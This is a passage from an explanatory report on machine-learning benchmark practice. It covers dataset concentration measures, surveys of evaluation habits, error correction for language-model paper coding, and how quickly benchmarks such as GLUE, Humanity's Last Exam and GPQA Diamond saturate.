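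Koch and colleagues reported more reassuring figures for a different measure, the share of papers listed in the catalogue. It listed 58.9% of 46,774 papers from ten leading conferences between 2015 and 2020, and those papers had received 89.3% of the citations. But the catalogue can list a paper without listing every dataset the paper used. Coverage also rose from 38.9% of the 2015 papers to 68.8% of the 2020 papers, so the start and end of the trend are based on rather different samples.

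It is hard to tell whether the gaps raise or lower the Gini coefficient. If volunteers preferred to enter results on famous datasets, the catalogue exaggerates concentration. If papers are missing at random, many datasets with only one or two uses drop out of the count, which can make use look more even than it was.

### Concentration and harm

Counts of dataset use do not measure how models behave, so even a complete catalogue could not show that a popular dataset is bad or that concentration hides any failure. Koch acknowledges this in the AIhub interview, explaining that the study aimed to estimate how much risk the field was running and did not test whether progress had been distorted or anyone harmed.

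Usage counts can show that a field relies on a few datasets, but finding bias in those datasets requires examining their contents. In face recognition, the catalogue showed that researchers relied on a small number of datasets. By the time of the study, the creators of MegaFace and MS-Celeb-1M, two of these datasets, had withdrawn them, and critics had found serious racial and gender biases in many of the others by examining the images. A little-used dataset could be just as biased, but fewer people would have checked it.

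Koch and colleagues also think some concentration is healthy. Researchers need time working on a benchmark to find out whether it is valid, and they need to agree on one before it can measure progress. Large datasets are expensive, and some require material that few institutions have, such as medical records. They worry about the extent of the concentration. In the interview, Koch adds a less respectable reason for it, which is that researchers may know of a more suitable dataset but choose the famous one to give their paper legitimacy.

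In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) examined 152 papers from 2019 to 2025 on general-purpose models that analyse satellite images for tasks such as mapping crops and floods. They used language models to extract the details from each paper, and people checked part of the output. The papers reported 1,046 evaluations on 401 benchmarks. The three most popular benchmarks accounted for only 10.6% of the evaluations, and 35% of the papers used none of the top ten. Without a common set of tests, nobody can rank the models from the published results. Scores can also differ between papers that use the same benchmark. One model scored 30.1 in one paper and 62.2 in another on the same images of cashew plantations, apparently because the papers tested it differently.

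The Gini for these 401 benchmarks is 0.51, with a 95% interval from 0.47 to 0.55. This is close to the uncorrected 0.50 for the invented task with five datasets, where one dataset had 60% of the uses. A Gini of about 0.5 can therefore describe a field where most work uses one test or a field where papers have hardly any tests in common. Corley and colleagues also found that the yearly Gini was stable after 2023, while the number of benchmarks appearing in only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025.

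### Counting again without Papers With Code

Nobody appears to have repeated Koch and colleagues' count for the whole field, and doing so has become harder. Meta closed Papers With Code around July 24 and 25, 2025, according to *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025*, a page on CodeSOTA, a site that competes to replace it. CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code* (2026) reports that the closure came without notice and that the catalogue had 9,327 leaderboards by then. Researchers can use old copies of the data, which are still on GitHub, to check the results for 2015 to 2020 and perhaps add a few years, but they need another source for anything after the closure.

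In mid-May 2026, Niels, an engineer at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, launched a new site under the old PapersWithCode name. A week later, Niels reported that it had about 3,000 evaluation results (*Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*, 2026). When someone submits a paper, AI adds the task labels, code links and results. Niels began with the models in Hugging Face's own software library, so a count made from the site then would mostly have reflected that choice. Even once the site is larger, its Gini coefficient could differ from the 2020 figure simply because software now collects the data differently.

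*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much bigger shared database, with results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, but its records are evaluation runs. A leaderboard operator who runs 500 models on one test can add 500 records, whereas Koch and colleagues would count a paper comparing 500 models on one dataset as a single use.

The best prospect is probably to have language models read the papers themselves. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, did this to extract the datasets used in 104,482 papers from 22 conferences between 2020 and 2025. The number of papers using ImageNet peaked in 2022, although the yearly total of papers grew by half over the next two years. The number using GSM8K, the harder mathematics test MATH, and MMLU, a multiple-choice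 exam in many subjects, rose sharply from 2023. Researchers had evidently moved away from some older datasets, but Xue and colleagues do not report a Gini coefficient, so it is unclear whether use spread across more datasets or concentrated on the new ones. The share of papers that present a benchmark also rose, from 10.07% in 2022 to 18.16% in the part of 2025 they covered. If most of those benchmarks found few users, that alone would raise the Gini coefficient.

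Their collection overlaps with that of Koch and colleagues only in 2020, when it has 264 papers from the core machine-learning and theory conferences, compared with 4,703 for 2021. To connect the two collections, someone would have to run the same extraction on the papers from 2015 to 2020 and check whether the median is again near 0.60.

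## Reading papers by hand and questioning their authors

Papers With Code could show that a paper used ImageNet, but not what its authors concluded from the result or whether they also tested in other ways. Finding that out requires reading the paper or asking its authors, which several teams have done since 2019. Their samples are far smaller than the 26,691 papers Koch and colleagues used to calculate their Gini coefficients, and many cover a single subfield.

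### Designing the count

Suppose ten papers propose image classifiers. Nine test on one dataset each, and the tenth tests on eleven. Single-dataset papers are then 90% of the papers, but if each test on a dataset counts as one experiment, they account for 9 of the 20 experiments, or 45%. The share of papers is a better measure of how researchers usually work, and the share of experiments is better for seeing where a field's results come from.

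Whether coverage is too narrow depends on what the authors claim, so neither count can show it, and a reader has to note the claim next to the test. Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, did this for 52 papers on visual tools that help people inspect and improve models. They noted which datasets and models each paper used, and the range of models and data its authors meant the tool for. They concluded that evidence from a few experts and some well-known datasets often could not support the papers' claims.

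The choice of papers determines what the percentages describe. A random draw from a complete list is safest, but reviewers who want to compare fields or years may prefer to draw a fixed number from each. For *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) took 20 papers from each year of ACL, a leading conference on language processing, from 2017 to 2021. They added 75 from the computer-vision conference CVPR and 25 from MICCAI, a conference on medical imaging. Their overall percentages describe this mix and would need reweighting to describe the literature as a whole.

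The readers then fill in the same coding sheet for every paper. A sheet for studying narrow coverage might look like this:

| Field | What the reader records | A rule to settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Every dataset with a reported test score | Is GLUE one dataset or nine? |
| Tasks | The kind of problem in each test | Are recognizing and locating objects one task or two? |
| Languages | The languages of the test data | How many make a paper multilingual? |
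| Metrics | Each measure, with or without error bars | Are accuracy and error rate one metric or two? |
| Claim | The broadest conclusion the authors draw | Does a claim in the title count? |

These rules can change the result. In *Square One Bias in NLP*, Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard (2022) counted a paper as multilingual if it evaluated on three languages, or four if it was about machine translation, where an ordinary experiment already involves two. Under this rule, only 56.9% of the papers in ACL 2021's track on translation and multilinguality counted as multilingual, although none tested on English alone.

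Two people should code at least some of the papers separately to find out how much the answers depend on the reader. In *A Systematic Mapping Study on Testing of Machine Learning Programs*, Sherin, Khan and Iqbal (2019) had two people extract the data from all 37 of their papers and settled the differences in meetings. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, divided 445 papers among 29 experts and had 46 of the papers reviewed twice. They measured agreement with the Brennan–Prediger kappa, which subtracts the agreement that random answers would produce:

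κ = (share of answers that agree − 1/*q*) ÷ (1 − 1/*q*)

Here *q* is the number of possible answers. The average agreement score was 0.524, which means agreement on 76% of the papers for a yes-or-no question and 64% for a question with four answers. A difference of a few points between two of their percentages could therefore be due to who read which paper.

High agreement can also be misleading when the answer is nearly always no. Suppose two coders each pick 6 papers out of 100 at random and mark them "yes". They will still agree on about 89 papers, because both said no to most of them. The Brennan–Prediger kappa would be a respectable 0.77. Cohen's kappa, which accounts for how often each coder says yes, would be about zero.

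### How many papers to read

Careful reading is slow. Subramonyam and Hullman spent two to three hours on each paper, so it matters how many a survey needs. To estimate the share *p* of papers that have some feature, within a margin *e* at 95% confidence, reviewers need

*n*₀ = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *e*²

papers. Nobody knows *p* in advance, so the cautious choice is 0.5, which gives the largest answer. For a margin of five percentage points, *n*₀ is 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0025, or about 384. If the whole pool has only *N* papers, fewer will do:

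*n* = *n*₀ ÷ (1 + (*n*₀ − 1)/*N*)

For a pool of 7,595 papers, this gives 384 ÷ (1 + 383/7,595), or about 366. Ott and colleagues sampled 365 papers from a pool of that size, which is close to the calculated number.

If two people each coded all 384 papers at two to three hours per paper, they would need 1,500 to 2,300 hours in total, though a shorter coding sheet would reduce that. Halving the margin of error would require four times as many papers. Dividing the 384 equally among four fields would leave 96 in each, with a margin of ten percentage points.

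The formula assumes a random sample, but Ruder and colleagues read all 461 papers that had a talk at ACL 2021, out of 779 accepted to the main conference. If those had been a random sample, the margin of error would be below three points. They consider these papers representative, but the margin does not account for any differences between papers with talks and the rest.

### Which datasets the papers used

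Neural network pruning means removing parameters from a network to make it smaller or faster, ideally without losing much accuracy. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, read 81 papers on it. They searched the literature and recent conference proceedings, then added every pruning paper that any paper in their collection used as a comparison. The 81 papers reported results on 195 combinations of 49 datasets and 132 network designs. The most common combination, the VGG-16 network on the ImageNet dataset, appeared in only 22 papers. Most papers used three or fewer combinations.

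Nearly all the papers measured quality by accuracy at classifying images, even though they used forty-nine datasets between them. This is the clearest evidence in any of these reviews of a field that tests on a single task. Three of the six most common combinations used MNIST, on which simple models already exceed 99%. A large network can presumably lose many of its parameters before its MNIST score drops, so the score is a poor guide to how pruning would affect a model on a harder task.

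Pruning research was as fragmented as the satellite-image research that Corley and colleagues examined. More than a quarter of the papers compared their method with no earlier pruning method, and another quarter with only one. Blalock and colleagues had hoped to find out which methods work best, but concluded that they could not do so from the published results.

In *Image Classification with Small Datasets*, Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2022) found 26 articles from 2015 to 2021 on training image classifiers with few examples and no help from a larger dataset. They decided whether an article belonged by looking for experiments on small or reduced versions of popular datasets, which probably favored work on well-known datasets. The same kind of research done only with scarce medical or satellite images may have been less likely to qualify.

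Sherin and colleagues reviewed research on testing machine-learning programs, for example by changing an input in a way that should not affect the answer and checking whether it does. They narrowed 1,654 search results to 37 papers. Fifteen demonstrated a technique only on a small example or program, and just four included an extensive evaluation. A small example is a reasonable place to try out a new technique, but it is thin evidence in a field that aims to find faults before they cause accidents. The field was also very young, with 20 of the 37 papers dating from 2018.

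Two reviews of visualization tools for machine learning show how much the choice of papers affects benchmark counts. Subramonyam and Hullman found ImageNet in 9 of their 52 papers (17%), CIFAR-10 in 7 and MNIST in 6. In *Visualization for Trust in Machine Learning Revisited*, Chatzimparmpas, Kucher and Kerren (2024) collected 542 techniques up to September 2023. MNIST appeared in 57 of the articles (11%), CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 in 31 and ImageNet in 29 (5%). The MNIST shares are similar, but the gap for ImageNet is too large to be chance. Subramonyam and Hullman included only interactive tools meant to change a model or its data, and 20 of their 52 papers dealt with convolutional networks, which are often used on images. The larger collection includes many plots of ordinary tables, with 22 uses of a 1936 dataset of 150 iris flowers.

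Some researchers defend simple datasets because readers know them well. Many papers in Subramonyam and Hullman's review implied that a well-known benchmark made the work stronger. The developers of one tool, however, reported that they learned little from MNIST about diagnosing or improving a model because it was so simple.

*Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) reviews 204 papers that analyze data about students and teaching. Papers at the three conferences it covers used an average of 1.24, 1.40 and 1.48 open datasets. If every paper used at least one, then at least 76% of the papers at the conference with the lowest average used exactly one, as did at least 52% at the conference with the highest. Some of the papers may also have used private data. Of the 172 datasets, 132 each appeared in only one paper. These figures come from one applied field, and none of the reviews supports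 a figure for machine learning as a whole.

### How many papers look beyond accuracy

Ruder and colleagues argue that language researchers share a standard experiment, which they call "square one". It uses English data and optimizes for accuracy or F1, a score that combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Of the 461 papers from ACL 2021, 69.4% evaluated only on English and 38.8% used only accuracy or F1. All 18 papers in the sentiment-analysis track were English-only, though people express sentiment differently in different languages.

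The team then checked the papers for practical contributions in four other areas. They found work on efficiency in 17.8% of the papers, on multiple languages in 13.9%, on explaining a model's predictions in 11.7%, and on fairness or bias in 6.3%. More than half the papers had none of these, and only 6.1% had more than one.

The 6.1% is less striking than it first appears. When each direction is uncommon, papers that combine two will be rare even if researchers choose their directions independently. With the shares above, independent choices would produce about 35 such papers, and the actual number was 28, which is within the range of chance. Combinations that leave out efficiency are a better case for the argument. Independent choices would give 11 or 12 papers that combined at least two of languages, fairness and explanation without efficiency. Ruder and colleagues counted four. (It could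 be six, because their text gives a total of 26 papers with more than one direction, two fewer than their percentages imply.)

Researchers have an obvious scientific reason to keep to the standard experiment, since testing whether a new technique helps means changing only the technique. Ruder and colleagues reply that the effects may interact, so a technique that helps in the standard setting may do something different elsewhere. They cite a 2021 study by Renduchintala and colleagues of ways to make machine translation faster. These methods barely lowered translation quality but greatly increased gender bias, which researchers would have missed if they had measured only speed and overall quality.

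Hutchinson and colleagues looked at the test data and the analysis. Of their 200 papers, 195 evaluated a model.

| | ACL (97 papers) | CVPR (73) | MICCAI (25) | All (195) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested on data from the same distribution as the training data | 78 | 72 | 25 | 175 |
| Tested on data from a different distribution | 28 | 21 | 4 | 53 |
| Reported statistical significance | 24 | 0 | 7 | 31 |
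| Reported error bars | 10 | 6 | 10 | 26 |

Some papers did both kinds of test, but 142 of the 195 (73%) had no test under distribution shift. Papers rarely gave separate scores for slices of the data, and accuracy, the most common type of metric, weights all errors equally. In an example from Hutchinson and colleagues, a vision system's overall score gives the same weight to missing a pedestrian on the sidewalk as to missing one crossing the road.

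They found no fairness analyses, but only 20 of their papers came from ACL 2021, where Ruder and colleagues found such analyses in 6.3% of papers. At that rate, a random 20 papers would include none about a quarter of the time, so the two results may not conflict.

Hutchinson and colleagues do not treat these habits as simple carelessness, because testing on data that resembles the training data is a sensible way to find out whether a learning algorithm generalizes. Most of the papers set out to do this. They are concerned about developers who adopt the same tests to decide whether a model is fit for a particular use.

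### Whether benchmarks measure what they name

A paper can also test too narrowly when its benchmark covers less than its name suggests. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 that introduced language-model benchmarks or substantially changed existing ones. For each, they recorded the ability the benchmark was meant to measure, the task used to measure it, and the scoring method. GSM8K, for example, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its task is to answer grade-school word problems, and its scoring accepts only an exact match with the right answer.

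The reviewers found that 78.2% of the papers defined the ability their benchmark was meant to measure, but that nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for instance, means different things to different people. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 27% relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever questions are easy to get. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger of this with AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how a model will handle awkward numbers.

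Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, close to the share in Hutchinson and colleagues' sample, where 31 of 195 papers reported significance. These percentages describe how well researchers justify their benchmarks. A benchmark may be good even if its creators offer no such evidence, so finding the share that fail requires testing the benchmarks themselves. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks for convergent validity (whether scores agree with those on tests of similar abilities) and discriminant validity (whether scores do more than follow those on tests of unrelated abilities).

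### Asking the authors

Reading a paper can only reveal what its authors chose to publish. If a team tries a method on eight datasets and reports the three where it did best, a reader will count three, but a researcher can use a questionnaire to ask the team about the other five.

For *Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*, Bouthillier and Varoquaux (2020) sent a short questionnaire to authors of papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. They asked how many datasets and baselines (rival methods for comparison) each paper included, how the authors chose hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as how far the model adjusts at each step), and how often they repeated their runs. The response rate was 35.6% for NeurIPS 2019 and 48.6% for ICLR 2020.

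Respondents typically compared their method with about four baselines and reported about four results for each model on a task. Few tried more than 50 combinations of settings, and almost half of those who tuned their models did so by hand. Bouthillier and Varoquaux attribute these habits to the large resources that training requires, and point out that comparisons based on so few results have little statistical power.

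With response rates this low, the people who did not answer could greatly change the results. If half of the NeurIPS respondents say they did something, the true share could be anywhere from 18%, if none of the others did it, to 82%, if all of them did. Those are extreme cases, but a larger mailing with the same response rate would not narrow the range. Researchers who take experimental method seriously may also be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it.

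Respondents may also describe their own work too favorably. Most said they had tuned their baselines as well as their own models. But Brigato and colleagues, who read papers and reran methods, wrote that most papers on small-data image classification compared new methods with baselines that were poorly tuned or left on default settings. They then tuned an ordinary classifier and ten specialized methods equally carefully on five datasets, including satellite images, medical images and handwritten documents. Tuning raised the ordinary classifier's accuracy by about 13 points, and only one of the ten specialized methods clearly beat it.

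Both findings could be true, since they cover different groups of papers and an author who tried three settings can honestly claim to have tuned. Authors have a reason to describe their own work favorably. Reviewers may lean toward finding fault, since people who set out to document a problem also decide the borderline cases, and Ruder and colleagues call theirs a position paper. But reviewers can publish their coding for others to check against the papers, as Ruder and colleagues did, whereas nobody can check an author's memory of an unpublished experiment. Reading also avoids non-response, because reviewers can read a published paper without its author's cooperation.

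### Language models as readers

Bean and colleagues used a language model only to decide which papers were worth a person's time. Keyword searches reduced 46,114 papers to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then reduced those to 522 by applying three of the four inclusion criteria, and people cut the 522 to 445. On 50 papers that people had labeled, the model had an F1 score of 84%, where

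F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of selected papers that qualify, and recall is the share of qualifying papers that the model selects. People kept 445 of the 522 papers the model selected, so its precision was at least 85%. With an F1 of 84%, its recall was then at most about 83%, which suggests that it wrongly rejected at least 90 papers. The F1 score is rough because it is based on only 50 papers, and current models would probably do better. But people checked only the papers the model selected, so they could not recover any it had wrongly rejected.

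Other teams, including Corley's and Xue's, now have models code the papers as well. The models could mistakenly list datasets that a paper discusses but never uses, as the Papers With Code software did.

Even a small error rate can badly distort the count of something rare. Suppose 6% of papers test under some unusual condition. A model recognizes 90% of them but also wrongly marks 5% of the other papers. It will report

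0.06 × 90% + 0.94 × 5% ≈ 10.1%

which is well over half again as high as the true share. Reviewers who know the two error rates can work backward:

true share = (reported share − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 6%

To learn those rates, people have to code a random sample that includes papers the model rejected. That sample limits how precise the whole survey can be. If people check 300 papers that lack the feature, their estimate of the 5% error rate will be uncertain by about 2.5 points either way. This makes the corrected share uncertain by about 2.7 points, even if the model has read ten thousand papers. People who read 384 random papers without the model would estimate the 6% share to within about 2.4 points. The model saves work once it makes fewer mistakes. With an error rate of only 0.5%, the same check of 300 papers brings the uncertainty below one point.

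## How quickly benchmarks saturate

A benchmark can be popular long after it has stopped separating good models from better ones. To find out when that happens, researchers have to follow scores over time. Ott and colleagues did so with record scores from 2008 to mid-2021, taken from Papers With Code. They kept only series with at least five records spread over at least a year, which left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks. (A benchmark with several scoring rules can have several curves.)

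### Three shapes of score curve

Software then sorted the curves by shape into three groups.

| Shape | Curves | Share | A benchmark with this pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% | ImageNet |
| Early levelling-off | 378 | 35% | UCF101, on human actions in videos |
| Flat, then a late burst | 241 | 22% | PROTEINS, on classifying proteins |

Ott and colleagues rescaled every curve so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest became 1. A curve can therefore level off near 1 even when the best score is far from full marks. Suppose the record accuracy on a hard test rises from 20% to 38%, then to 39%, 39.5% and 40%. After rescaling, these scores are 0, 0.90, 0.95, 0.975 and 1, although the best model still gets 60% of the answers wrong.

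They also stretched all the curves to the same length in time, so "early" means early in a benchmark's own recorded history, which could be one year long or ten. The 35% describes how scores rose, but not how many months the rise took.

Ott and colleagues list three reasons why scores stop rising: methods may have stopped improving, researchers may have lost interest in the benchmark, or models may have reached its ceiling. Only the last is saturation, and it can't be distinguished from the others by the shape of a curve. The benchmarks with the 241 late bursts also looked stuck for a while, so it is risky to assume that a plateau means saturation.

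The selection rule excludes benchmarks that models solved in three steps or within ten months, as well as those that researchers tried twice and dropped. The 654 benchmarks analyzed are about a sixth of the 3,765 in the dataset.

### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation more directly for language models. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards, then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. The final 60 were between one month and nine and a half years old.

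For each benchmark with *n* questions, they compared the first and fifth scores on the leaderboard, *s*₁ and *s*₅:

standard error of the gap = √((*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) ÷ √*n*)

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) ÷ standard error of the gap

saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

The index is 1 if the first- and fifth-ranked models tie, and it falls toward 0 as the gap between their scores grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high at 0.7 or above and very high at 0.9 or above. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, 14 of them very highly.

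The formula uses √*n* where an ordinary standard error would use *n*. This treats a 1,000-question test as if it had about 32 questions, which makes the scores look much noisier. Akhtar and colleagues chose √*n* because their test sets ranged from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the full *n* the largest tests would hardly ever look saturated.

The choice matters a great deal. Suppose the first model scores 95% on 1,000 questions and the fifth scores 93%.

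| | With √*n* (about 32) | With the full *n* (1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 6.0 points | 1.1 points |
| *R* | 0.34 | 1.88 |
| Saturation index | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Category | High | Low |

Using the full *n* also has a drawback. The first and fifth models are the extremes of a group of five, so their scores will differ somewhat by luck alone. If all five were equally good and made their errors independently, the gap would average about 1.6 ordinary standard errors. With the full *n*, an *R* of that size gives an index of about 0.07, so a benchmark on which the top five were exactly equal would usually count as barely saturated. With √*n*, the same gap on 1,000 questions gives an index of 0.92.

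But the square root overcorrects on large tests. On 1,000 questions, the index stays in the "high" category until the first and fifth models are 3.4 ordinary standard errors apart. Five equally good models would produce a gap that wide less than 1% of the time, so the index can classify a benchmark as highly saturated when its top models really differ.

Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their choices affected the results. Switching to the full *n* left the benchmarks in much the same order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% of them (11 of 60) stayed in the same category. Using the top three models instead of the top five kept 48.3% in the same category. Most of the benchmarks that moved went to a neighboring category. The ranking from most to least saturated is therefore fairly stable, but the claim that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on the formula.

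### The missing ceiling

A tie among the top models indicates saturation if their scores are near the ceiling and stagnation if they are below it. The index cannot distinguish the two because it measures only the tie. It uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so the top model is at the ceiling whatever it scores.

The two invented leaderboards in the first section illustrate the problem, because both have an index of 0.97. The top five models score between 98.4% and 98.9% on leaderboard A, which is at the ceiling, but only between 39.5% and 41.8% on leaderboard B.

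Real benchmarks can also have similar index values at very different top scores. MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, has an index of 0.92, with the top five models scoring between 98.2% and 99.2%. LiveBench, a mixed test whose creators regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99, with top scores of about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call the LiveBench case stagnation, so at least one of the 29 "saturated" benchmarks is not saturated by their own definition.

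The distinction matters in practice because stagnation can end. In slides presenting the work, Akhtar and colleagues cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as a test on which models were stuck until model design improved. A developer who had retired it as saturated would have discarded it just before it became informative.

### Age, size and secrecy

The paper's three main conclusions are weaker than they sound: that older benchmarks are more saturated, that larger test sets resist saturation, and that keeping a test set private does not help.

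Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years. This difference is not statistically significant. If each age group had about 20 benchmarks, the standard error of the difference would be around 16 points, which is larger than the difference. Age also stood out in a regression on several properties, but Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish from their data why older tests might saturate. The figure for young benchmarks may be more useful, because it shows that more than two in five had lost most of their power to separate the top models within two years, at least by this index.

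The finding about test size follows partly from the formula. Suppose the first and fifth models always score 95% and 93%, and only the number of questions changes:

| Questions | Saturation index |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 0.70 |
| 100,000 | 0.33 |

The models are the same in each of these rows. Larger tests allow finer comparisons, so the formula is reasonable in this respect, but a correlation between test size and the index is not independent evidence that large tests last longer. A better check would be whether the gap between first and fifth place, in percentage points, closes more slowly on large tests.

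The evidence on whether secrecy slows saturation comes from Akhtar and colleagues, who compared four private benchmarks with 56 public ones. They found no meaningful difference and rejected the hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster, but with only four private benchmarks they could hardly have detected a difference. If private benchmarks saturated as often as public ones, about half the time, all four would still escape saturation by chance about 6% of the time. Even if none of the four had saturated, the result would have missed the usual 5% significance threshold.

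The data give some support for using expert-written questions. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, although the types of benchmark differed in age, which makes them hard to compare. Switching from multiple choice to free answers made no visible difference to saturation. This comparison is fairer because it sets 28 benchmarks against 31 of similar age.

Akhtar and colleagues also recommend updating tests continually, and cite Dynabench, BIG-Bench and a framework for testing several qualities at once as designs that resist saturation. None of the three is among the 60 benchmarks they analyzed, and they excluded BIG-Bench because it lacked suitable leaderboard data. Their analysis did include two regularly refreshed tests, LiveBench and the programming test LiveCodeBench, which had indexes of 0.99 and 0.77. New questions can prevent memorization without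 making a test harder.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE came out in April 2018. That October, Google's language model BERT raised the best score from 72.8 to 80.5. By July 2019, about fifteen months after the release, the best score had passed the estimated human score.

GLUE's creators released SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight tasks, in May 2019. The best system in their paper scored 71.5 and people scored 89.8, so the new benchmark restored a gap of about 18 points. Microsoft's DeBERTa closed that gap in January 2021, about twenty months after the benchmark's release, with a score of 90.3. The record rose by only one more point, to 91.3, before active competition ended in 2022.

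Two of Ott and colleagues' explanations fit that last stretch, which looks like saturation. Wrong labels and ambiguous questions may have left little to gain above 91. Researchers were also losing interest as they moved from models tuned for a single task to general models, which they tested on mathematics problems and broad exams. The record alone is not enough to tell these causes apart.

Scores above the human estimate were also hard to interpret. A system that scores 91 on SuperGLUE agrees with the answer key more often than the people in the comparison did. This could be because it reads better or because it has learned more about how the annotators tended to answer.

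### Humanity's Last Exam

By 2024, leading models were getting over 90% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that many developers used. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI responded with a much harder test, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Its questions come from specialists in dozens of subjects, including mathematics, the natural sciences and the humanities. Each has a short, checkable answer that a web search should not quickly turn up. The researchers intended it to be the last closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind.

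| Date | Best score | Version |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Under 10% | The set at launch |
| Around the end of 2025 | About 38% | 2,500 questions |
| August 2026 | 55.5% | 2,158 text-only questions |

The first score was low partly because the organizers rejected questions that existing models could answer. Some of the early gain may therefore have come from testing models that the organizers had not used to choose the questions.

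The middle figure is an estimate based on the saturation study, in which Akhtar and colleagues report a gap of 11.4 points between the first and fifth models and a standard error of 9.26 points. These values are consistent with scores of about 38% and 26%. The best score roughly quadrupled between the exam's launch and its publication in *Nature* in January 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

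At that point the exam still separated models well. Its saturation index was 0.22, and with an ordinary standard error the 11.4-point gap would be almost nine standard errors. By August 2026, the leaders were much closer together. According to Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 55.5% and its Claude Opus 5 54.9%. On 2,158 questions, a comparison of two such models' averages would be statistically significant only if they were at least about three points apart.

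These two models come from the same company, so their near tie is weak evidence of whether rivals were also catching up. A model that scores 55.5% may have fewer than 44.5 points left to gain, depending on how many of the recorded answers are right. Wrong answers are a particular worry with questions that only a few specialists can check.

At least one major ranking replaced the exam less than two years after its launch. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* marked the original as "legacy" and instead used HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge.

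### Tests retired during 2026

The company Artificial Analysis runs its own tests of language models and combines the results into a score called the Intelligence Index. Its announcements of which tests it adds and drops are a convenient record of how quickly benchmarks now saturate.

In January 2026, VentureBeat reported that the company had removed three widely quoted tests: MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), AIME 2025 (a mathematics exam) and LiveCodeBench. According to The Decoder, the best overall score dropped from 73 to 50. No model had become worse; the score dropped because the new mix of tests left the top models more room to improve.

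On June 16, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, because it no longer distinguished the leading models well enough. The company also replaced two tests of AI agents with harder versions: Terminal-Bench, in which a model completes tasks through a computer's command line, and a simulation of customer support. On September 4, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, as saturated.

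GPQA Diamond is a useful check on the saturation index. When the benchmark appeared in November 2023, GPT-4 had the best result in its creators' tests, at 38.8%. In the leaderboard data that Akhtar and colleagues used, the top five models scored between 82.9% and 87.7%. With 198 questions, those scores give an index of about 0.88. The index was already high some months before Artificial Analysis decided the test was no longer useful.

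The two agent tests introduced in June did not last long either. Artificial Analysis later announced that it was replacing Terminal-Bench 2.1 with version 4.0, and the customer-support test with one on automating office work. By late November, the index described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* had nine tests. Of the nine in the June version, only one, a test of factual recall, remained in much the same form. Three others had been replaced by harder or refined versions, and five were gone.

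This is fast, but benchmarks are also retired for reasons other than saturation. The company gave saturation as its reason for dropping IFBench and GPQA Diamond. In other cases, it wanted more realistic tasks, better grading or private questions that developers could not train on. Its index is meant to rank the newest models, so the company also has reason to drop a test as soon as the leading models get similar scores, even if the test still separates weaker or cheaper models. The company continued to run IFBench on new models after removing it from the index.

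Many of the replacements are small, which makes their scores less precise. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, while MMLU-Pro has 12,000 questions. At a score of 50% on 66 tasks, the standard error can be as large as 6 points, so two models' averages might have to differ by 17 points for the difference to be statistically significant. On MMLU-Pro, two models near 90% would need to differ by only about 0.8 points. Each model gets three tries at every Terminal-Bench task, which reduces the effect of luck on a given task but does not increase the number of tasks.

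Under the saturation index, a 66-task test with scores around 50% would count as highly saturated from the start unless the first- and fifth-ranked models were at least 15 points apart. A harder test gives models room to improve, but evaluators may only be able to detect large improvements with confidence.

### Mastery or lost resolution

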